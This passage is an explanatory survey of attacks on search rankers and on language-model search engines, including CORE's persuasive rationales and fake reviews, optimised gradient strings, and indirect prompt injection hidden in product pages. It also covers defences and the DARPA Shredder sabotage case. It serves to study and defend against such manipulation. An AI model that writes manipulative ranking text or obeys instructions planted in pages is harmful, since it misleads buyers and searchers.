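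Wang and colleagues also searched for words that would work for a whole set of queries. These words were less effective than words chosen for each query, but they still caused large rank shifts. Some words recurred even when the researchers attacked each query separately. "Acceptable" lowered the scores of pages on many unrelated subjects, and "tornadoes" raised them. The researchers suspected a bias from BERT's original training or from the search data, but did not establish the cause.

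Website owners often want their pages to rank highly for many related queries, such as "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, designed an attack for groups of about 20 such queries. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Each action either adds one word to the start of the document, up to five in total, or replaces one word with a synonym, up to 50 in total. After each action, a surrogate scores the document for every query in the group. If the document fails to pass a chosen competitor for even one query, the program receives a fixed penalty. Otherwise, the reward is the document's largest lead over that competitor on any of the queries, plus a bonus for natural wording.

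The target documents had average ranks between 95 and 100. With five added words, they rose by an average of 36.7 places, and 48.6% of them moved up for every query in their group. The synonym version gained 27.8 places, compared with 16.9 for an adapted form of PRADA. But adding five terms picked at random from the queries raised documents by 32.6 places, so much of the elaborate method's benefit again came from avoiding obvious spam. Even with the best method, only 6.5% of placements reached the top ten.

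### Sentences written by language models

Later attacks add whole sentences without changing the original text. EMPRA takes the embedding of a sentence from the document, moves it towards the query, and turns the result back into words. Other methods mix several kinds of change. Bigdeli and colleagues describe RL-MARA, which uses reinforcement learning to combine changes to words, phrases and sentences. They also describe its successor, AttChain, in which a language model rewrites longer stretches of text using repeated feedback from the ranker.

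CRAFT trains a language model to write one sentence that will raise a given passage's rank for a given query. To collect training examples, it gives a language model the query, the passage and the five top results, and has it propose sentences. CRAFT inserts each sentence at different points in the passage and checks the new rank. If none does well enough, it gives the model the best attempts and has it try again, for up to five rounds. The sentence may not contain the query or answer it directly. It must include at least five key terms from the query and the top results, or words close to them in meaning, so CRAFT is partly a fluent form of keyword stuffing.

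The researchers kept 5,580 successful examples and trained another language model to reproduce such sentences. They then improved it with pairs of its own attempts, one that reached the top ten and one that narrowly missed. For each pair, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(s^+) - \log \pi(s^-)\big]\Big)$$

where *π(s⁺)* and *π(s⁻)* are the probabilities that the model gives to the successful and the unsuccessful sentence, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the successful sentence. This last stage increased the share of passages that rose from ranks 51–100 into the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

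Bigdeli and colleagues compared the attacks on MS MARCO passages. The table gives the share of passages that reached the top ten and the perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity means more ordinary wording, and the original passages scored 45.1.

| Attack | What it changes | From ranks 51–100 | From ranks 996–1000 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
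| PRADA | Replaces words with near-synonyms | 1.2% | 0.0% | 118.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Adds words at the start | 12.9% | 4.2% | 135.3 |
| EMPRA | Adds sentences | 43.5% | 10.7% | 40.0 |
| AttChain | Rewrites longer stretches | 34.5% | 12.2% | 46.5 |
| CRAFT | Adds one sentence | 44.5% | 22.2% | 42.5 |

CRAFT and EMPRA performed almost equally on passages that started in the middle of the ranking, but CRAFT did much better on those at the bottom. CRAFT also added fewer words. The MS MARCO test was unusually hard because, for 125 of its 200 queries, the search for training examples had found none good enough to use. On a 2019 benchmark with another 200 queries, CRAFT moved 79.5% of the middle group and 56.9% of the bottom group into the top ten.

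In one case, a passage about employee tax forms ranked 72nd for a query about how to fill out an income tax return. CRAFT added an opening sentence about checking each section of the return carefully, and the passage rose to 4th. The sentence gave the user no useful information. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, additions usually worked best at the start of the text, which was the most effective position for 63% of the middle-ranked passages from which CRAFT drew its training examples.

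CRAFT learned from one ranker's responses, and the researchers tested its passages on four others. Two of these also process the query and the document together, and 43.1% of the middle group reached the top ten on each. The figure was 27.6% on a ranker that compares separate embeddings of the query and the document, and 19.0% on RankZephyr, a language model that orders a list of documents. Only about 5% of documents from the bottom of the ranking reached the top ten on either of these last two models.

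The paper leaves unclear how much access to the ranker a trained attacker needs. It describes a model that can work without further access, but its published procedure tests every candidate sentence on the ranker and keeps the best one. The success rates would presumably be lower without those tests.

Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model classify 200 of CRAFT's failures. Among passages from the middle of the ranking, the most common problem was that the new sentence repeated what the passage already contained. Among those from the bottom, the new sentence and the passage were usually about subjects too far apart. For example, a sentence about the length of a day on Venus did not help a page about waiting times for disability hearings.

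### New documents instead of altered ones

A language model can also write an entire document for the attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to three misleading health documents and asked it to write another. In-context learning means that the model imitates examples in its instructions without retraining. The attacker needs no access to the ranker, and the perturbation has no limit because there is no original document to preserve. This is evasion in the usual sense, since the ranker does not learn from the new documents, although the paper calls it poisoning.

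The tests covered 49 health questions for which experts had labelled documents as helpful or harmful. When the examples came from unrelated questions, GPT-4o's documents outranked about 90% of the helpful documents on average across four rankers. There were few helpful documents to outrank, at most ten per question.

GPT-4o's documents ranked about as well without the examples, when it received only the question and the position to defend. A ranker estimates relevance, and a fluent false answer to the question is relevant, so these results are better evidence that the ranker doesn't check truth than that it is sensitive to small changes. The examples did make the documents harder to detect. On the 27 questions from 2021, 94.3% of the documents passed as harmless, compared with 83.4% without the examples. But GPT-4o was also the detector, so another model might catch more of them. GPT-4o judged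 that only 85.2% of the documents for these questions, and 67.9% of those for the other 22, took the intended position.

### Why a rank is harder to control than a label

An image classifier computes its scores for both "dog" and "cat" from the image that the attacker alters. In a ranking, the attacker's page must outscore other people's documents, so two attackers who use the same method cannot both be first. If the tenth result scores 2.8, an attacker who raises his page from 2.0 to 3.0 reaches the top ten. If the owner of the page he displaced then improves it to 3.2, he falls back out, even though neither his own page nor the ranker has changed.

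In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the average gain from five added words fell from 36.7 places to 34.2 as they added documents to the collection over four rounds. When they removed documents instead, the gain rose to 55.3 places. They also retrained the ranker each time, so the number of competitors doesn't explain all of the difference.

An attacker also learns less from ranks than from scores. Suppose the next document is 0.3 points ahead, and two synonyms would each add 0.2 to the target's score. Using both would move the target ahead, but a PRADA attacker tests them one at a time, finds no change in rank and discards both. Good competitors are also hard to pass. PRADA's success rate was lowest, at 84.5%, for pages that began between ranks 11 and 20.

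### Defences and their cost

Filters work best against badly written text. In Bigdeli and colleagues' 2026 tests, a classifier trained to recognise badly formed sentences passed only 4% of the documents altered by Wang and colleagues' method. Documents altered by CRAFT passed more often than those altered by any rival attack, and a spam filter flagged them about as often as it flagged the originals. Stricter settings would catch more altered text but also remove more legitimate documents.

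Liu and colleagues tried changing the ranker itself. After each round of attacks, they marked documents that had risen more than 20 places as suspicious and retrained the ranker with these labelled irrelevant, a method that resembles adversarial training. The attackers also updated their methods between rounds. After four rounds, the average gain from the strongest attack had fallen from 36.7 places to 17.4, and the share of its placements in the top ten had fallen from 6.5% to 0.8%. The average gain from random query terms had fallen from 32.6 places to 7.2.

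These figures measure the attack, not how well the retrained ranker orders honest documents. The researchers applied the rule to documents they had attacked themselves. On the open web, a page may also climb 20 places because its owner improved it, and retraining would then penalise the improvement.

Bigdeli and colleagues proposed further defences in 2026 but did not test them. A search engine could check whether a document keeps its rank when the query is reworded or when a separately trained ranker scores it. CRAFT's lower success on RankZephyr offers some support for the second check, although almost a fifth of the middle-ranked passages still reached the top ten. Such checks also require running more models for every search.

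Another proposal is to train rankers so that small edits cannot cause large changes in rank. This would not protect against newly written documents, and it could make the ranking of honest pages less accurate. If a query asks which county Toledo, Ohio, is in, adding a sentence that names Lucas County can turn a useless page into a correct answer. A ranker trained to discount small additions would rank that page too low.

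## Ranking manipulation in search engines built on language models

Many search engines now answer questions directly. Someone who asks for a good camera gets a few recommendations from a language model that has just read product descriptions and web pages. Many of these were written by people who profit if the model recommends their product. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing content so that it features more prominently in such answers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, traces the term to a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues.

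### From question to answer

The engine first sends the question to an ordinary web or product search, which returns a few results. In some engines, a reranker then shortens this list. The engine puts the text of the results into a prompt with the question and its own instructions. The language model then orders the results, or writes an answer that cites some of them.

Many of the neural rankers in the previous section score each document separately. A language model usually reads the whole list at once, so sellers can write text that compares their product with named rivals. The order of the list also matters. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's recommendations largely followed the order in which the search engine returned the products.

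A page must pass several stages before an answer cites it. Martinez writes the chance as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{cited}) = \Pr(\text{search}) \times \Pr(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{search}) \times \Pr(\text{cited}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

He cites a study in which ChatGPT answered without searching the web in 57.8% of runs. Suppose an engine searches 42% of the time, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in 30% of the cases where it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 1.3% of answers. Rewriting the page so that the engine cites it in 42% of those cases, instead of 30%, raises the share of answers to 1.8%. But if the new wording also cuts retrieval from 10% to 7%, the share falls to 1.2%, slightly lower than before the rewrite.

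### Strings, instructions and arguments

Jin and colleagues pose the attack as a search for a text *T* that minimises

$$-\log p_\theta\big(z \mid q,\, I(T)\big)$$

Here *q* is the query, *I(T)* is the list of items with the attacker's text included, and *p_θ* is the probability that the model generates *z*, an output that puts the attacker's product in the top few places.

One approach is to append an optimised string to the text being ranked. The string may look like gibberish to a person. An attacker with a model's weights can use gradients to find tokens that reduce the loss. Jin and colleagues start with 20 exclamation marks and make 2,000 rounds of changes on a surrogate model given a few of the target's rankings.

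The attacker can also hide an instruction to the model in their page, a method called indirect prompt injection. The model receives the engine's instructions and the page's text as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow a sentence in the page that it should process only as content. Stock commands are fairly easy to detect because they don't fit the surrounding text.

Jin and colleagues' method, CORE, manipulates rankings with a fluent argument that contains neither gibberish nor commands. A language model writes a rationale for ranking the products in the order the attacker wants. CORE appends this rationale to the target product's description and queries the search model. If the resulting order differs too much from the desired one, CORE revises the text and tries again. Another version turns the rationale into a fake customer review.

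In CORE, the best texts put the target product in the top three in 86.6% of trials and first in 80.3%, averaged over four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3). The target always started last among about ten products and almost never rose without the added text. The same model wrote the arguments and reviews and then ranked the products, which may have made those texts more effective.

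### The attacks of 2024

Kumar and Lakkaraju had demonstrated these ideas two years earlier by appending optimised strings to product descriptions. They used a gradient method that others had developed to make chatbots break their safety rules. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) later compared this method with 14 others in *GEO-BENCH*.

Pfrommer and colleagues did not need access to the model's weights. They used one language model to propose texts and kept those that raised the target in another model's ranking. Martinez reports that the group's texts raised a target by about three places on a service from Perplexity, an AI search company. The researchers supplied the web addresses themselves, so the experiment tested how the engine used the pages but not whether it would have found them.

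Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, manipulated commercial products, including Bing Copilot and Perplexity. According to Martinez, they raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. They also made a model choose some plugins up to 7.2 times as often. Some of their texts used obvious tricks, and others used ordinary persuasion. The products have changed since then, so these figures show only that the weakness existed.

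### GEO-Bench

Each of these studies used its own products, prompt and ranker, so their results did not show which attack was strongest. GEO-Bench tests 15 methods under the same conditions. (Aggarwal and colleagues had already used almost the same name for an unrelated set of queries.) GEO-Bench contains 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and uses each of the 729 items in turn as the target. A method may change only the target's description.

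The ranker gets the same prompt every time, with the items in ten random orders, and Nimase and colleagues take the target's median rank. They use the same ten orders before and after the change, so a lucky position in the list cannot pass for a successful attack. For a target that moves from rank *r_b* to rank *r_a* in a list of *L* items, the gain is

$$\frac{r_b - r_a}{L-1}$$

A move from last to first scores 1. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is just under one place.

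Three of the methods, STS (Kumar and Lakkaraju's), RAF and StealthRank, are white-box attacks that use the ranker's weights to optimise a string. The two black-box attacks, Zero-Shot and TAP, prompt a language model to write a persuasive addition. Zero-Shot does this once. TAP, adapted from Pfrommer and colleagues, tests each suggestion on the ranker, keeps the five best and prompts the model for variations on them, for up to five rounds.

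The remaining ten methods rewrite the description in a fixed style without querying the ranker. Quotes, Citations and Statistics add what their names suggest, and Authoritative makes the wording more confident. LLM Guidance puts a summary for the language model at the top of the description, and Content Improvement combines all the styles.

The table gives the average gains for the two black-box attacks, the three white-box attacks and the six strongest rewrites. The last column is for a cross-encoder, a ranker like the BERT models in the previous section.

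| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.129 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.122 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.177 | −0.103 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.004 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.106 | 0.149 | −0.029 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
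| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.288 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.135 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.115 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| STS (30 targets only) | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

On Llama, TAP gained about 1.6 places in a list of ten and moved 24% of targets into first place. Zero-Shot used the same model to write its additions but gained less than a third as much, so most of TAP's advantage came from testing on the ranker. TAP's lead over Content Improvement was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

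The white-box attacks were the weakest, even on Llama, whose weights they had used. However, they optimised their strings with their own prompts, and the benchmark scored those strings with a different one. TAP could test its suggestions with the benchmark's prompt. The results therefore show that optimised strings transfer badly from one prompt to another. Nimase and colleagues did not test how well a gradient attack would do with both the weights and the benchmark's prompt.

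The most effective methods were broadly the same across the language models but often different on the cross-encoder. Adding quotations raised a product's rank on every language model but lowered it on the cross-encoder. StealthRank had little effect on the language models' rankings but worked better on the cross-encoder, perhaps because its strings repeat product words such as "blender". All four language models date from 2024 and three are fairly small, so the gains may differ in size on current engines.

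Gains also varied with the products and the test procedure. TAP reached 0.32 on the largest dataset, while no method exceeded 0.07 on one of the smaller ones. When Nimase and colleagues scored the same texts from StealthRank's own software in two ways, the average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared procedure. The two evaluations differed in the prompt, the format and the handling of product order, and the researchers did not separate the effects of these differences.

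### Why detection does not stop the attacks

Nimase and colleagues tried three filters. The first searches for promotional words and phrases, and the second flags text with unusually high perplexity. The third uses a language model to check whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

Perplexity detected the optimised strings but none of the other edits, because the persuasive texts were more predictable than the originals. The language-model judge did better. For every method that gained at least 0.05, it scored a random edited description higher than a random original at least 70% of the time, and 95% of the time for TAP.

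To use the judge as a filter, though, a platform has to choose a threshold. Nimase and colleagues chose one at which the judge flagged 6% of the originals, the same share as the word filter. At that threshold, the judge caught only 31% of the Content Improvement texts, and most of those had not promoted their product anyway. The next table shows the gain on Llama that remains after the filters replace each flagged text with the original.

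| Method | No filter | Judge | Word filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, 8B attacker model | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, 14B attacker model | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

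The two filters catch different texts, so using both reduces the attackers' ranking gain more than using either alone, but together they flag 10% of the original texts. Thresholds also transfer poorly between catalogues. A threshold set on four of the datasets to flag 5% of honest descriptions flagged 43% on the fifth. None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge, so an adaptive attack might do even better.

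### Scoring persuasion

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a filter specifically for persuasive text. One of the attacks they studied added a CORE review to the listing for a car-engine hose. The supposed customer describes his needs, names rival hoses that disappointed him, and explains why this one was better. The hose rose from tenth place to first.

SCI-Defense asks a language model to score each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof (such as claims that everybody buys the product), urgency, comparisons with rivals, and a narrative that leads to a verdict. The overall score is the larger of a weighted average and, if the highest single score *m* is at least 0.65,

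$$0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)$$

SCI-Defense flags a listing with an overall score of at least 0.55. A single device scored at 0.8 gives 0.59 and gets the listing flagged, but a text that scores 0.5 on all five devices gets only 0.5 overall and stays below the threshold. Two further checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance. Flagged listings go to the bottom of the ranking, and the platform can tell the seller which device caused the problem.

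SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the fake reviews in a test on 1,152 CORE attacks, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. The share of attacks that ended in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. In a smaller test, rewriting or truncating every listing before ranking stopped about as many attacks as SCI-Defense. But rewriting pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three and truncation pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

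In a catalogue of a million listings, a 1.2% false-positive rate would produce about 12,000 false flags. If only 1,000 listings contained attacks and the system caught 930 of them, roughly 93% of its flags would be wrong.

The attacks were also unusually easy to recognise. Their median length was 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest texts, and a simple length limit caught 80–87% of them. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts, only 17.5–19% reached the top three, but SCI-Defense barely lowered that figure. SCI-Defense also worked less well on web pages, where it detected 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews. It caught only 2–3% of descriptions with a more authoritative tone or added statistics, though such single rewrites rarely reached the top three in these tests.

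In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts. A stronger model from the same family gave similar judgements. Three of the paper's four named authors also wrote CORE, and the title page lists TopCited.ai, which already runs the system in production. Independent tests with other attacks would be more convincing.

### Protecting both the selection and the answer

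Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, defend against rewrites that keep a page's facts and change how it presents them. Their system, GEO Defender, first retrains a reranker on pairs of documents. For an original page *d⁺* and its optimised version *dᵃ*, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r(q,d^+) - r(q,d^a)\big]\Big)$$

where *r* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the retrained reranker gives to a document and the one it had before. The formula resembles the one used to train CRAFT, but here training lowers the optimised text. Further terms teach the reranker to prefer other honest pages to the rewrite and to keep the order of honest pages intact.

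Some rewritten pages still get through, so GEO Defender also gives the answering model written advice on which sources to distrust. Another model compiles this advice by comparing successful and failed defences, and the answering model needs no retraining.

Li and colleagues tested seven rewriting methods on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without a defence, 50.3% of answers used the rewritten page as a source. GEO Defender reduced this share to 6.2%, while a perplexity filter had almost no effect. A fixed warning in the prompt reduced it only to 47.0% and also made GPT-5.5 use noticeably fewer honest sources.

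The 50.3% figure overstates the effect of the rewriting because it includes answers that would have cited the original page anyway. The defence was trained to rank the optimised version of a page below the original, even when both state the same facts. A page that went from being used often to hardly at all may have lost citations it deserved.

### Do the gains reach a real search engine?

Most of these experiments give the language model the attacker's text directly. The best-known claim about GEO, that it increases visibility by up to 40%, has the same limitation. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five Google results for each query and modified one of them. They measured that source's share of the words in the answer, giving less weight to words further down. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. Martinez points out that this does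 not mean 40% more readers or a better chance that the engine will find the page.

Retrieval can reverse the gain. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test environment that contains 171,003 documents and includes the retrieval and reranking stages. Optimising only a page's body text made the page about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 at retrieval and 16% less likely to reach the top ten after reranking. Final citations fell by 6%.

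Rewriting styles also work in fewer settings than GEO-Bench's averages suggest. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 study that used the same ten styles, tested 54 combinations of method and subject area and found significant gains in only three. The gains shrank as more competitors optimised their pages, because when one source takes up more of an answer, less is left for the others.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, add that benchmarks often compare methods that are allowed to make different kinds of edits. In GEO-Bench, for instance, TAP can only add text to a description, while Content Improvement can rewrite all of it. A difference in their scores may come as much from this freedom to edit as from the quality of the method.

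Effects on actual visitors are even harder to establish. Martinez cites a website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after its owners optimised some pages. Visits to the pages they had not optimised had already risen 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. One statistical estimate was that the changes had multiplied visits by a further 1.82, but a test of whether this was due to chance was inconclusive.

Search professionals call forbidden techniques such as keyword stuffing and link farms "black-hat". Li and colleagues cite tests by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which the retrieval stage of deployed engines removed pages that used these traditional techniques, but manipulation aimed at the language model still worked.

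According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain took about 20 minutes to get ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to present him as an accomplished hot-dog eater. He did it by publishing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. Unlike in most of the experiments above, the engines had to find the page themselves. But his page had little competition because hardly anyone searches for the subject, and a new page about the best camera would face far more.

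### What Google forbids

In March 2025, Google defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or to manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". Its current definition also covers attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", which appear in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google announced the change on 15 May 2026 as a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) stresses that it applied existing rules and added no new ones.

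Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and may lower an offending site's ranking. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google can now act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into an AI answer. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended its guidelines to a new category of spam in user-generated content (content that visitors post on other people's sites).

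The rule may be harder to enforce than to write. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of stopping manipulation at its source. Google also has to distinguish manipulation from the work it encourages in its own guide to "Optimizing for generative AI search".

### Optimisation or manipulation?

If many people search for "the best and cheapest smartphone", an engine is likely to recommend a shop that claims to sell exactly that, even if the claim is false. Nestaas and colleagues used this example to show why they could not clearly separate manipulation from legitimate search optimisation. Traditional optimisation encourages site owners to match the words of a query, and to penalise this shop, an engine might have to check whether its phones really are the best and cheapest.

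Researchers classify the same edits differently. GEO-Bench treats adding quotations, citations and statistics, and adopting a more authoritative tone, as "white-hat", or legitimate, optimisation. Yu and colleagues class all four as manipulation because the rewriting model may invent evidence or inflate claims. Li and colleagues distinguish optimisation from manipulation by intent, since the mechanism is the same. But their reranker receives only the text, so it will treat an honest owner's page and a manipulator's page the same way if the wording is similar.

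Martinez proposes four tests based on the content. The facts must remain true, the evidence must be genuine, and the page must not contain hidden instructions to the model. The seller must also disclose his commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. Adding a real test result with its source would normally pass. The hose review fails because its customer is invented, no matter how natural the writing sounds.

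The argument for giving sellers some freedom is that the ranking was never neutral. Jin and colleagues argue that language models keep the order of the search results, which makes small businesses and independent creators hard to find. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotional language could also hurt small publishers who describe their products honestly. On this view, sellers may promote their products as well as they can, as long as they tell the truth.

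Others object that accurate text can still distort a ranking. Nimase and colleagues worry that results will reflect which sellers edited their descriptions rather than which product suits the buyer. If one of two equally good cameras ranks higher only because its description sounds confident, the buyer learns nothing about either camera from the ranking. Once both sellers adopt the tone, neither has an advantage over the other, but any seller who writes plainly is worse off.

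Sometimes a listing's text alone cannot show whether it is manipulative. In one of Yu and colleagues' attacks, a listing claimed to suit every vehicle "from cars and trucks to motorcycles and RVs". SCI-Defense caught fewer than 1% of such listings, because they contain none of the five persuasive devices it detects. The same claim would be useful information if the part did fit all those vehicles. Yu and colleagues conclude that a platform would need a further system to check such claims against the query and the product catalogue.

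## Sabotage in the DARPA Shredder Challenge

Crowdsourcing means opening a task to many people, usually over the internet, and combining what they contribute. Like a ranking based on links, it is vulnerable to sabotage by anyone who can contribute. In November 2011, one person dragged pieces around an online jigsaw puzzle and wiped out a day and a half of work by 342 volunteers. The website logged every move, so researchers could later measure the damage and the repairs.

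### An open puzzle board

The puzzle came from the Shredder Challenge, a contest run by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA published images of five shredded documents and offered $50,000 to the first team to piece them together and answer questions about them. The smallest puzzle had 224 pieces and the largest 6,068, according to Cebrián in *Time-Critical Social Mobilization*. Almost 9,000 teams registered. After 33 days, DARPA (2011) announced that a small San Francisco team had won, using software that suggested matches for people to check.

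Manuel Cebrián led a rival team at the University of California, San Diego, which put the puzzles on a shared virtual board. Anyone could join and move any piece. If the team won, a volunteer would receive a dollar for each correct match, the person who recruited the volunteer 50 cents, and that person's recruiter 25 cents. *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* (Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues, 2014) analysed the data from this board, which attracted about 3,500 participants. The team started two weeks late but finished three puzzles in four days and rose to second place.

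The volunteers were good at correcting honest mistakes. When someone separated two correctly joined pieces in the third puzzle, others rejoined them within two minutes in 79% of cases and within an hour in 94%. At most 10% of the users contributed half of the progress.

### Five attacks

The first attack came 38 hours into the fourth puzzle. One attacker spent 8 minutes scattering the largest groups of assembled pieces. Volunteers began to repair them, so he switched tactics and piled pieces on top of one another for 47 minutes. The volunteers had to unstack the pieces before they could look for matches. His 416 moves, made at about 0.15 a second, destroyed what the crowd had built with 39,299 moves. The team took the board offline for 12 hours and restored an earlier version.

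Stefanovitch and colleagues identified four more attacks over the next two days:

- The second was very small and had no visible effect.
- The third was a burst of piling that lasted 133 seconds. One attacker made 190 moves, about 1.5 a second, and broke 88 correct links between pieces.
- The fourth, also by piling, was the largest. It spanned 72 minutes, of which 19 were attack. In the long gap between its two phases, volunteers tried to repair the damage and failed. The team took the board down for another 8 hours and restored it a second time.
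- The fifth went unnoticed at the time, and its method remains unclear.

The attacks ranged from fewer than 200 moves to more than 5,000, and from 0.1 moves a second to more than 10. These speeds led the team to suspect a large group of attackers. The journalist Mark Harris later interviewed the main saboteur, whom he calls Adam. In Harris's *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge shows why we can’t have nice things* (2015), Adam instead attributes the speed to a board feature for selecting many pieces at once, which he used to drag large areas of the puzzle into a single heap.

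To find the attackers, Stefanovitch and colleagues replayed the moves as a video and linked accounts that had logged in from the same internet address. Many users who looked suspicious turned out to be volunteers making frantic repairs. Eight accounts had carried out the known attacks, and the researchers concluded that only two people controlled them. This was a small Sybil attack, although the extra accounts mainly helped the attackers evade bans.

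The saboteur also claimed to have recruited helpers on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the project with Cebrián, accepted this claim in Nautilus' *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (2014). The study he co-wrote is more cautious, finding a brief rush of users at about the right time but never more than two known attackers active at once. Occasional vandals would have been hard to tell from ordinary users who made a few bad moves and left, but any who came did little damage.

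### Why destroying cost less than building

A volunteer has to find where each piece belongs, while an attacker can drop it almost anywhere. If volunteers had to compare every possible pair to find the matches, 10 scattered pieces would require 45 comparisons and 100 pieces would require 4,950. The attacker's work would grow tenfold, but the volunteers' work would grow 110-fold. Colours, lines and handwriting let people skip most of these comparisons, but the work of repair is still likely to grow faster than the work of destruction.

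In the first attack, the crowd had needed about 95 moves for each one the attacker made. The third attack allows a direct comparison of damage and repair, because the team did not notice it and left the repair to the volunteers. Sixteen of them made 628 moves in 199 seconds and restored 86 of the 88 broken links. Stefanovitch and colleagues estimate that the repair took about eight times as much working time as the damage. This estimate comes from a single small attack, and the volunteers never managed to repair the larger ones by hand.

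### What rollbacks and bans achieved

Rollback removed most of the attacker's advantage, since the team could restore the puzzle from its log without solving it again. But the team could not recover the 20 hours the board was offline, and the board was still vulnerable to the same attack.

The team blocked the saboteur's accounts and internet address, but this worked only briefly, because he opened new accounts and connected through a neighbour's wireless network and a virtual private network, which hides a user's real address. According to Harris, the team also stopped users from stacking pieces, made registration compulsory and limited users to one move every 30 seconds. UC San Diego adds that the team introduced a reputation system and restricted the last puzzle to a group drawn from the 20 best performers.

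After the attacks, 98% of the people who had already worked on the fourth puzzle came back at least once, but no new users joined. The crowd also took about ten times as long as before to recover from a setback. Stefanovitch and colleagues report that it completed only about 10% of the puzzle in the remaining two weeks, but UC San Diego counts the puzzle as completed in its news release. They may be using different standards, because a team could answer DARPA's questions without reassembling a whole document. The San Diego team finished sixth.

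Stefanovitch and colleagues conclude that the attacks did their main damage by driving volunteers away, since the pieces could be restored from backups. Activity clearly declined, but the defences could also have reduced it. A limit of one move every 30 seconds would slow any crowd, and compulsory registration could put off newcomers. Comparing activity before and after the attacks cannot separate these effects from that of the sabotage. Cebrián said he was "fully confident" that his team could have solved the challenge within a week without the sabotage, but the fourth puzzle was twice the size of the third, and the fifth was larger still.

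Harris suggests that the episode may also have turned DARPA away from crowdsourcing, because the agency had issued no such challenges since 2011. However, *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020) cites a March 2012 news report about another DARPA contest that relied on social media.

### Trial and error instead of optimisation

The saboteur tried something, watched what happened on the board, and changed his method when the volunteers or the team responded. He did not solve a formal optimisation problem, and he had no loss function, gradient or surrogate model.

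One could formalize the saboteur's task as choosing at most *k* moves that leave as few correct links as possible. If the pieces form a rectangular grid, a greedy algorithm would start with pieces that have four correct neighbours, because moving one of them breaks four links. The saboteur's third attack broke fewer than one link for every two moves. He didn't need to be efficient, because moves took almost no effort and the board accepted all of them.

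Parts of his behaviour do resemble the attacks in earlier sections. Like an adaptive attacker, he changed his approach in response to each defence. In an email to the team, he described taking enough pieces off the visible board to make the puzzle difficult, but "not so much that people would immediately notice". This is an informal version of the limit those attacks place on pixel changes or the number of altered words.

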